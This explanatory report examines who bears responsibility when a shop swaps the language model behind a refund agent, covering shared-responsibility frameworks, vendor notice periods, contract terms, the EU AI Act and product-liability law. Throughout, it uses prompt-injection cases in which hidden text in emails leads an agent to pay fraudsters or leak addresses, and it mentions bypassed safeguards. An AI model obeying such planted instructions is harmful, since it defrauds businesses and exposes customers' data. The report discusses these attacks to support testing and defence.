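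The shop should decide before the release what would make it roll the release back. Abbas and colleagues set limits on severe failures, and a cheaper model that exceeds one is unacceptable however much it saves. One confirmed payment to an attacker might be enough reason to suspend automatic refunds while staff investigate.

To go back to the old model, the shop needs the system prompt, guard threshold and settings that it tested with that model, because it may have changed them for the new one. Conversations already under way would be handed off to the old model, which might also read notes that the new one had saved. The shop should rehearse switching back before it has to do so.

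The vendor may also have retired or withdrawn the old model, so the shop needs a second model that has passed the same tests, preferably from another vendor, or a way to send every claim to staff until it has one.

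## How do vendors, developers and users divide responsibility in practice?

When a vendor retires a model, it usually recommends a replacement and leaves the testing to its customers. If a shop's new model issues refunds it shouldn't, the shop loses the money. Vendors' standard contracts leave most such losses with the developer. Industry frameworks divide the work of preventing them among several parties.

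### An idea from cloud computing

When companies began moving their software onto rented servers, they weren't sure who was liable for a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes the arrangement the industry settled on, called *shared responsibility*. The cloud provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, and each customer secures its own data, accounts, settings and applications. A customer who rents bare machines has more to secure than one who buys a finished application.

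Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*, applied this division to language models. If the shop builds its own application on a hosted model, the vendor secures the model and its training data, the shop secures the application, and both filter prompts.

Many cloud faults clearly belong to one side. If the shop leaves a database open to the public, the shop is responsible, not the cloud provider. Responsibility for a prompt injection is harder to assign. Suppose hidden text in an email gets the refund agent to send a stranger another customer's address. The attack works only if the model follows the hidden text, the tool can look up other customers' orders, and the database holds their addresses. The vendor could have trained the model better, the developer could have restricted the tool, and whoever manages the data could have kept the addresses elsewhere, so each can reasonably blame the other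 two.

### The CoSAI framework

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is meant to settle such disputes in advance by naming exactly one accountable party for each component. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project under the standards body OASIS. The framework has five layers and separates being accountable for a component (answering for the result) from being responsible for it (doing the work).

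| Layer | What it would cover in the shop | Accountable parties |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Refund policy, staff training, compliance | The organisation using the system |
| Information | Customer records and rules on who may read them | The organisation, and the model provider for its own data |
| Application | Harness, prompts, guard and refund tool | The application developer and any supplier of agent software |
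| Platform | The service that runs the model | The platform provider and the model provider |
| Model | Training, testing and documentation of the model | The model provider |

A layer can have two accountable parties because it contains several components. The framework also lists eight roles: model provider, data provider, platform provider, operator of the model-serving software, supplier of agent software, application developer, governance staff and user. One company can have several roles. For example, the shop wrote its own harness, so it is the application developer, the supplier of agent software and the organisation using the system.

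In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are each responsible for part of the failure. The example doesn't include a model swap, but we can infer how one would affect each party's responsibility.

| Party | Duty in the example | After a move to another vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Answers for how easily the model falls for injections and documents known weaknesses | Passes to the new vendor |
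| Platform provider | Keeps customers' systems isolated from one another | Passes to a new host if the model runs elsewhere |
| Application developer | Builds guardrails, checks inputs and limits access to data | Stays, but the prompts and guard need new tests |
| Deploying organisation | Classifies data, decides what the chatbot may read and plans for incidents | Stays, but a different company now receives the data |

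Accountability for the model moves to the new vendor, and the other parties have more work. If the new vendor keeps data for longer, as Anthropic does for Fable, the organisation may have to reconsider which records the chatbot can read. It will also need to update the contacts in its incident plan.

Suppose injections succeed five times as often on the new model. The new vendor is responsible for the model's weakness, but the shop chose the model, and CoSAI's framework makes customers who build on a hosted platform responsible for evaluating models and selecting vendors. If the vendor had documented the weakness, the shop would have little to complain about. If the shop had instead bought a finished help-desk product, the product's provider would choose the model, and the framework lists no duties for the customer at the model layer. The shop might never learn about the swap, but it would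 still have to honour its own refund policy.

CoSAI's framework is less convincing for applications that use several models. It makes the platform provider responsible for a single interface with consistent security controls, and the model providers accountable for "consistent safety features". But OpenAI can't make Claude refuse the same requests as GPT, and CoSAI's own rule doesn't allow several accountable vendors for one component. In practice, the developer is often the only party that can run the same tests on all the models.

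Duties also depend on how independently an agent acts. The refund agent pays small claims without approval and leaves only the exceptions to staff. This probably puts it at the fifth of six levels of autonomy, where agents at the lowest level only provide information. At the fifth level, the framework requires a test of the agent's off switch every month or after each deployment, and the shop would be wise to count a model swap as a deployment.

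### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI system into platform, application and usage, and generally gives responsibility for security to whoever performs a task. The platform includes the model and the filters for harmful inputs and outputs. The application needs its own safety system to inspect what goes into the prompt and the model's exchanges with plugins and data sources. Usage covers access controls, acceptable-use rules and user education.

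This three-layer framework is simpler than CoSAI's five-layer one, but it puts the model and the service that runs it in the same layer. Unlike CoSAI's, it therefore doesn't show that a developer who switches to another company's model on the same cloud service has changed the model's maker but kept the host.

The frameworks also differ on who filters prompts in a finished application. Manral gave much of that work to the company using the application, while CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the application's safety systems. Two companies could therefore follow different published frameworks and each expect the other to do the filtering. CoSAI leaves penalties to law and contracts.

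### How much notice developers get

The time a developer has to test a replacement model depends on the vendor. The table draws on OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Microsoft's *Model retirements*.

| Company | Usual terms | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants | Faster for safety or compliance reasons; as little as two weeks for previews |
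| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Some partner clouds set their own dates |
| Microsoft | Retirement date set 18 months after launch | Shorter notice for security or compliance problems |

A model's retirement can leave developers little time to test a replacement. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire from its API on 22 January 2027, giving developers 60 days, including the Christmas holidays, to test Opus 5.5 or find an alternative. Some may have chosen Opus 4.5 for its security, since attacks in the Arena succeeded less often on it than on any other model. Newer Claude models also reject any temperature setting other than the default, so developers who ran earlier tests at temperature 0 can't repeat them under the same conditions.

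OpenAI hasn't always given six months' notice. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complains of a shutdown "without required notice".

OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost". The advice doesn't include rerunning attacks. OpenAI also scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5's shutdown, and recommended another tool, Promptfoo. Developers who kept their regression sets in Evals had to move them while replacing the model.

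Developers who buy access through another company may get less warning. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. DigitalOcean, which resells access to models, normally emails customers 14 days before a retirement, though it may adjust that notice period for models from vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Databricks' *Retired models policy* says that partners may set shorter notice periods than its own. Developers who use a reseller should follow the model vendor's announcements as well as the reseller's.

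The work of replacing a model can also pass from one company to the next. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation platform that their workflows would fail unless they replaced the models themselves. Some of those users may never have thought of their business processes as software.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

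Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the service "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate. Customers have to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They must also tell their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 also made customers solely responsible for how they used outputs. OpenAI warranted that the service would broadly match its documentation, and it had to email customers if an update materially reduced the service's functionality. A customer who wanted to leave then had five business days to give notice. It isn't clear that a rise in successful injections from 2% to 4% would have counted as reduced functionality, and five days is very little time to detect such a rise. OpenAI replaced this version on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas,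 a site that tracks changes to terms, so current customers may have different rights.

Both vendors offer an *indemnity*, a promise to pay a customer's costs when someone else makes a claim against that customer. The indemnities mainly cover claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, such as copyright. They wouldn't cover a fraudulent refund or a leak of customers' addresses.

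Using several models can weaken even this protection. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, exclude outputs that a customer has combined with other companies' products, and outputs produced after the customer disabled or ignored safety features. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from combining its outputs with technology it didn't provide. If GPT drafts a product description and Claude rewrites it, each vendor could argue that its indemnity doesn't cover the text because the other vendor's model was involved.

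A customer that breaks Anthropic's usage policy has to cover the cost of resulting claims against Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went further and required customers to cover claims related to their applications. Each vendor has its own usage policy, so a developer who adds a fallback model from another vendor has to check that the application complies with both policies.

Even when Anthropic is liable, it generally owes no more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A shop that spends £200 a month could recover at most £2,400, while the emails asking for £95 refunds in the earlier example could cost the shop £3,800. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses from suspending its service, which it may do when the law prohibits it from providing it. After an order like the one of June 2026, the shop would have to cover its own losses from the interruption.

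### Whose instructions the model should follow

Vendors also publish documents about how much authority developers and users have over a model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. They give text in files and tool results no authority by default.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude generally trusts developers more than users and treats instructions inside an email or document as information. Developers can restrict what Claude does, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users when it can't help, so they can look for help elsewhere.

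With either vendor's model, a hidden instruction in an email shouldn't be enough to get a refund. But the developer has to make the harness label the email as outside material, and should explain in the system prompt what customers are allowed to ask for. If the shop's harness sends each email as a user message instead, the model may give the customer's words a user's authority.

These documents describe what the vendors want their models to do. The Arena's results show that models from both companies sometimes follow hidden instructions anyway, so a similar policy at the new vendor does not replace testing the new model.

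### A flaw in several vendors' models

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make refund agents pay, and that the attack works on models from three vendors. Under CoSAI's framework, each vendor is accountable for its own model and should publish its vulnerabilities, but nobody is clearly in charge of coordinating the three. If one vendor announces its fix before the others are ready, attackers can use the announcement to attack the other two vendors' models. The researcher therefore has to tell all three and agree on a publication date with them.

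The shop also needs to know, because it can act sooner than the vendor, for example by limiting refunds to the original card the same day. A vendor might retrain its model or change its guard model, and either could affect honest customers, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. If the vendor's fix is a new model, the shop has another swap to test.

Contracts can also require developers to report problems to the vendor. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* require developers who connect an app to ChatGPT to promptly report vulnerabilities in their own interface. The shop would be mostly responsible for warning its customers, because the model vendor doesn't know who they are.

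Getting a vendor to accept a report can be difficult. The Security Boulevard article says its author's colleagues found flaws in several AI tools that let outsiders steal data or alter a system's memory, and vendors "almost universally" replied that this wasn't their problem. It says the vendors took responsibility for the model itself but treated prompt injection, browser security and user error as out of scope, and classed some attacks as social engineering or misuse. The author's company looks for such flaws, so it has an interest in vendors taking these reports more seriously. The article also doesn't name the vendors or quote their full replies.

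The vendors' position has some merit. A model vendor can't change the permissions in another company's application. Prompt injection also has no single fix, because training a model against one kind of attack leaves others that work.

The argument is weaker when the vendor also makes the application. A company that sells an AI browser controls both the model and what the browser lets the model do, so it can't blame another developer for the permissions. Excluding all prompt injection also conflicts with CoSAI's example, which makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to it.

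When models from several vendors share a weakness, each vendor can defend itself by pointing to the others. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic pointed out that other models could produce the same exploit demonstration. This was relevant to whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, but if every vendor answered every report this way, nobody would fix the weaknesses their models share.

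### What an end user can do

Users of a vendor's own app can get much less notice than developers. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it made no change to the API at that time. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but is keeping it in the API until April 2027.

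OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after they objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some users found the newer GPT-5.2 less warm, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect health concerns and discourage users from forming relationships with the model.

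Those users noticed a change in how the model spoke to them, but they would have had no comparable way to notice that hidden instructions in a web page now worked twice as often. Measuring such a change can take more than a thousand runs on each model, which is too much to expect of a user.

CoSAI asks users to follow acceptable-use rules, share only the data they need to and report anything odd. That seems fair for the shop's customers, who didn't choose the model and may not know that a model is reading their emails. A customer who reports a missing refund can't be expected to know which model caused it.

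The shop's staff need more information. Staff who review the claims that the agent passes on should know when the model changed and what the tests found. If the new model tends to misread discount codes, for example, they can check claims that involve those codes more carefully.

Users who pick a model from a menu usually don't know how each option performs in that application. A developer can help by offering only models that have passed its tests and by showing which model answered. When an app replaces a model automatically, a useful notice would also list any permissions that carry over, so that a user who had let the old model send emails could decide whether to let the new one.

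OpenAI makes users responsible for what its own agentic features do on their behalf. It expects them to set suitable limits, review the agent's actions and watch their accounts for incorrect payments. After a model change, a user can reasonably lower a spending limit or require approval for purchases. But reviewing every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent, and a user can set a limit only if the application offers one.

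## What does the law require of vendors, developers and users?

A vendor's contract can leave the shop to bear a loss, but it can't cancel either company's legal duties, and it doesn't bind a stranger injured by a product. The two most important laws here are the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that make and use AI, and its new Product Liability Directive, which determines who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Both can apply to a British shop that serves customers in the EU.

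Neither law has a rule specifically for model swaps, but both have rules about a "substantial modification". Much of what they require after a swap depends on whether the new model counts as one.

### Three roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes three roles:

- The provider of a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a model that can do many kinds of task and puts it on the market.
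- The provider of an AI system develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

The shop built and runs its refund agent, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. If it had bought a finished help-desk product, it would be only a deployer. The shop's customers have neither role.

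The vendor has legal duties for the model, and the company that builds on it has legal duties for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. When the shop changes vendors, the new vendor takes on the model duties, and the shop keeps its own.

Under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A deployer needn't control the technology, so a shop whose supplier picks and swaps the model is still a deployer.

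### What a model vendor has to tell developers

Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to give up-to-date documentation to companies that intend to build on their models. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. It must include, among other things, the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the input formats and sizes the model accepts, the technical means of integrating it, and information about its training data.

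Model providers must give these documents even to companies that only intend to use the model, so the shop can ask for them before it switches. But the documents don't have to include attack success rates or a comparison with the previous model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also run adversarial tests. They must give the details to the EU's AI Office but don't have to share them with the shop, so the shop still has to run its own tests.

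These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Fine-tuning rarely makes a developer a model provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider itself. The Commission's test, set out in its *General FAQ*, is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

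Suppose the shop fine-tunes an open model whose maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the shop would need to train on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. If its past refund emails come to 10 million tokens, training on them would use one 500,000th of that amount.

Even above the threshold, the new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only its changes to the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on all the duties that come with that risk.

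The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to safety. Seth and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless code can remove most of a model's refusals, and such fine-tuning uses only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The threshold also doesn't apply to an ordinary swap, because a developer who changes the model name in a request hasn't modified any model. It then matters whether the developer has modified the *system*.

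### The refund agent's duties today

The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can have a loan. Deciding whether to refund a kettle isn't a listed use, so the agent is probably not high-risk and a swap won't trigger a new official assessment.

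The agent still has to meet the transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images or sound must mark the output in a way that software can detect. According to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026), providers of some systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking, and fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

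A swap could break either arrangement. If the shop relies on its system prompt to make the model introduce itself as AI, the new model may not do so. The shop can fix this by having the harness add the notice to every email. If the old vendor marked the text, the new one might not, or might use a mark that the harness strips out, so the shop should check the new vendor's marking before it switches.

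### Is a new model a substantial modification?

For a high-risk system, a change of model can have much larger legal consequences. Suppose the shop buys a tool that ranks job applicants, which counts as high-risk. The tool's maker must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A substantial modification legally makes the tool a new system, which needs a new assessment.

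Article 3(23) sets two conditions. First, the maker didn't foresee or plan the change in the original assessment. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

A model swap usually doesn't change the application's purpose, so the dispute is over whether the change was foreseen and whether it affects compliance. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a similar case, in which the vendor of an applicant-ranking tool replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr treats the answer as open. It depends on whether such an update was anticipated in the original assessment, or whether it fits an exception for systems that keep learning.

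There are good reasons to say yes. Replacing the model, which is the core of the tool, changes more than fine-tuning does, and Schnurr already lists fine-tuning among the changes that may affect compliance. The law also requires accuracy and robustness, and upgrades can reduce both. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, it matters whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, it matters whether a software update makes new attacks possible. A swap often makes the tool vulnerable to some attacks that used to fail.

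The arguments on the other side start from the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change that the assessment foresaw, however large. The Blue Guide also allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, so a maker whose tests show no loss of accuracy or robustness has a strong case. Schnurr argues that requiring a new assessment for every update would be disproportionate, because AI systems change constantly and makers might put off improvements, including safer models. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, received support for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a light rule, although it says they bear no responsibility for the content.

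The exception in Article 43(4) seems a poor fit for a model swap. It covers systems that continue to learn after release, within limits the maker set in advance, and replacing one model with another isn't learning. The maker would do better to rely on the general rule about foreseen changes.

I doubt that an authority would accept a plan that said only that the maker may use any future model, because the maker wouldn't have assessed anything. A plan that named the tests, the pass marks and the limits on what could change would be much stronger. It might require, for example, that a new model ranks applicants from each demographic group about as accurately as the old one, and resists the same hidden instructions in CVs. A swap that met those conditions would be a planned change, but if it failed them it would fall outside the plan, and the test results would show that it had affected compliance.

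The same reasoning applies to routers and fallbacks. If the original assessment covers all three models that a router can choose, sending an applicant to the second instead of the first isn't a modification, but adding a fourth model is. The maker can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several models, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat a combination that serves one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).

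Some harmful changes may still fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation is, and two of the others use its score. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients, but the scores now mean something slightly different, and a system that watches for complications may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. No system has undergone a substantial modification. Several small updates to one system can also add up to a large change, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of their combined effect.

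Under the Blue Guide, a maker carrying out a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the modification didn't affect. After a model swap, the maker of the applicant-ranking tool might be able to skip a test of who can log in, but few of the tests that depend on the model's output.

Official guidance on these requirements is unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that separate guidelines on Article 25, which covers substantial modifications by other parties, are in preparation. The classification guidelines themselves were not final on 20 November, according to Legal 500. Neither set will bind the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final.

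### When the customer becomes the provider

Article 25 also determines who must do the new assessment. If the tool's maker swaps the model, the maker remains the provider. If the shop swaps it and the change counts as a substantial modification, the shop becomes the provider and takes on the maker's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that customers generally can't modify off-the-shelf tools in this way. A tool that lets customers connect any model is an exception. If the maker instead offers a menu of models it has assessed, picking one is a planned change.

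A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If the shop builds an applicant-ranking tool on a general-purpose chat assistant, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the model.

The original provider then has to help. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, its duties include supplying technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act doesn't seem to require the company making the change to tell the original provider, as Schnurr notes, so the provider may not learn of its duty to help until somebody asks.

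Suppliers of models and tools must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added AI models to this rule by name, and it applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if they release them as open source. The provider of an applicant-ranking tool that uses models from three vendors would therefore need an agreement with each of them, including the vendor of a fallback model that rarely runs. Breaching these rules on help and agreements can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

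A vendor that bans high-risk uses may still have this second duty. Schnurr points out that the ban removes the duty to help a new provider, but the rule on written agreements has no such exception. A developer choosing a replacement model for a high-risk system should first check whether the new vendor bans such uses, since it may refuse to help even if the old one helped.

### The high-risk rules apply from December 2027

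The duties for high-risk AI systems aren't yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
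| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Model swaps also matter during the Act's transition period. A high-risk system that is already in use when the rules for it start to apply stays outside the Act unless its maker significantly changes its design afterwards. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, "significant change" means essentially the same as "substantial modification".

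If the shop's applicant-ranking tool goes on sale in early 2027, it could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, but a model swap in 2028 might bring it under all of them. The maker may be unable to avoid the swap, because vendors often retire models within two years. A maker that hopes to benefit from the exemption should find out how long its model will stay available.

### Which harms the Product Liability Directive covers

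The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation, which injured people can claim under the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

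The directive would cover few of the refund agent's likely failures. To show which failures it covers and which it doesn't, suppose the shop also sells a smart kettle under its own brand, with a language model that controls the heating.

| What happens after the swap | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays £3,800 to fraudsters | No. The loss is purely financial, and only individuals can claim. |
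| The agent refuses a refund that it owes a customer | No. The loss is purely financial. |
| The agent sends a stranger a customer's address | Not by itself, but it covers any medically recognised psychological harm that results. |
| The kettle heats while empty and burns its owner | Yes, including income lost through the injury. |
| The fire destroys a kitchen worktop | Yes. |
| The fire destroys the kettle, or a printer used only for work | No. |

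Liability for false advice is less clear. The agent might tell a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use, and she might scald herself. Under the directive's recitals, information isn't a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that a newspaper with inaccurate health advice wasn't a defective product. The directive's text doesn't settle whether a court should treat the agent's answer like the newspaper's advice or treat the agent as software that malfunctioned.

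Where the directive doesn't apply, victims depend on other laws, such as national rules on contract, negligence and data protection. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Who pays for the kettle fire?

The shop sells the kettle under its own brand, so it counts as the manufacturer. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, including updates, that was still under the manufacturer's control. The shop chose the new model and installed it remotely, so it can't defend itself by showing that the kettle was safe when sold.

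The model vendor may be liable as well. The directive covers makers of components, including software, if the manufacturer agreed to the component's use and a defect in the component made the whole product defective. Deciding what was defective is hard. If the new model ignored a clear signal that the kettle was empty, the owner could blame the model. The vendor would reply that every language model makes mistakes and that a kettle should have a cut-off switch that works without the model. I find the vendor's argument persuasive for a kettle, where a simple switch would have prevented the fire, but weaker for a product whose safety has to depend on the model's judgement.

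If the vendor and the shop are both liable, the owner can claim the full amount from either one, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the owner, but a liability cap in the vendor's terms might still limit how much the shop can recover from the vendor.

A third company may be responsible if it made the swap. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A repair firm that installed a different model without the shop's agreement could count as the manufacturer under this rule. If product-safety law defines substantial modification for the product, the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way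 that the manufacturer's risk assessment hadn't foreseen, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The same definition can determine which directive applies. A kettle sold in 2025 falls under the old directive. But if a model swap in 2027 is a substantial modification, then under the recitals the kettle counts as a new product from the date of the swap, which would bring it under the new directive.

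A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if an attacker contributed to it. If hidden instructions in a recipe website made the kettle overheat, and the kettle was defective because it was open to such an attack, the attacker's role wouldn't reduce what the shop owes the owner. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so keeping an old model doesn't in itself make the product defective. But a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe.

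Records matter in court as well as in testing. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A shop that can't show which model was running when the kettle caught fire would struggle to defend itself.

### Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answer

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot comes from Canada. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply after buying a ticket. Another page of the website said he couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay.

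Air Canada suggested that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. It also found that the customer didn't have to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

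The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It had no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't consider whether a supplier should share the cost. But its reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the shop's new model offers a customer a refund that the old one would have refused, the shop would be unlikely to escape liability by blaming the swap.

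### US state laws

California has written a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers vendors, developers and companies that use finished products. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. For example, the shop could present evidence that the vendor had changed the model without warning.

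Other state laws regulate the companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires large developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to have safety plans and report serious incidents. A shop that calls such a model through an API hasn't trained it, so the law doesn't apply to the shop, even if it changes vendors often.

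Laws about particular uses of AI can apply to the business using the application. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on applicants or staff, and has required them to disclose when they use it in employment decisions. An Illinois employer could be liable if its applicant-ranking tool became biased after a model swap, even if the tool's maker made the swap.

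### Two US cases test how far liability extends

One US case came close to dividing responsibility between the maker of an application and the supplier of its model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology and helped integrate it.

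The order decided only that the allegations were enough for the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether Google was liable or for what share. The case is also a weak precedent against an ordinary model vendor that sells API access to thousands of companies, because Google's alleged involvement was much closer.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday directly, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent in screening applicants. In 2025, she let him invite other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. These rulings were preliminary too, but they suggest that applicants could sue the maker of hiring software, as well as the employers that use it, if a new model treats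 them unfairly.
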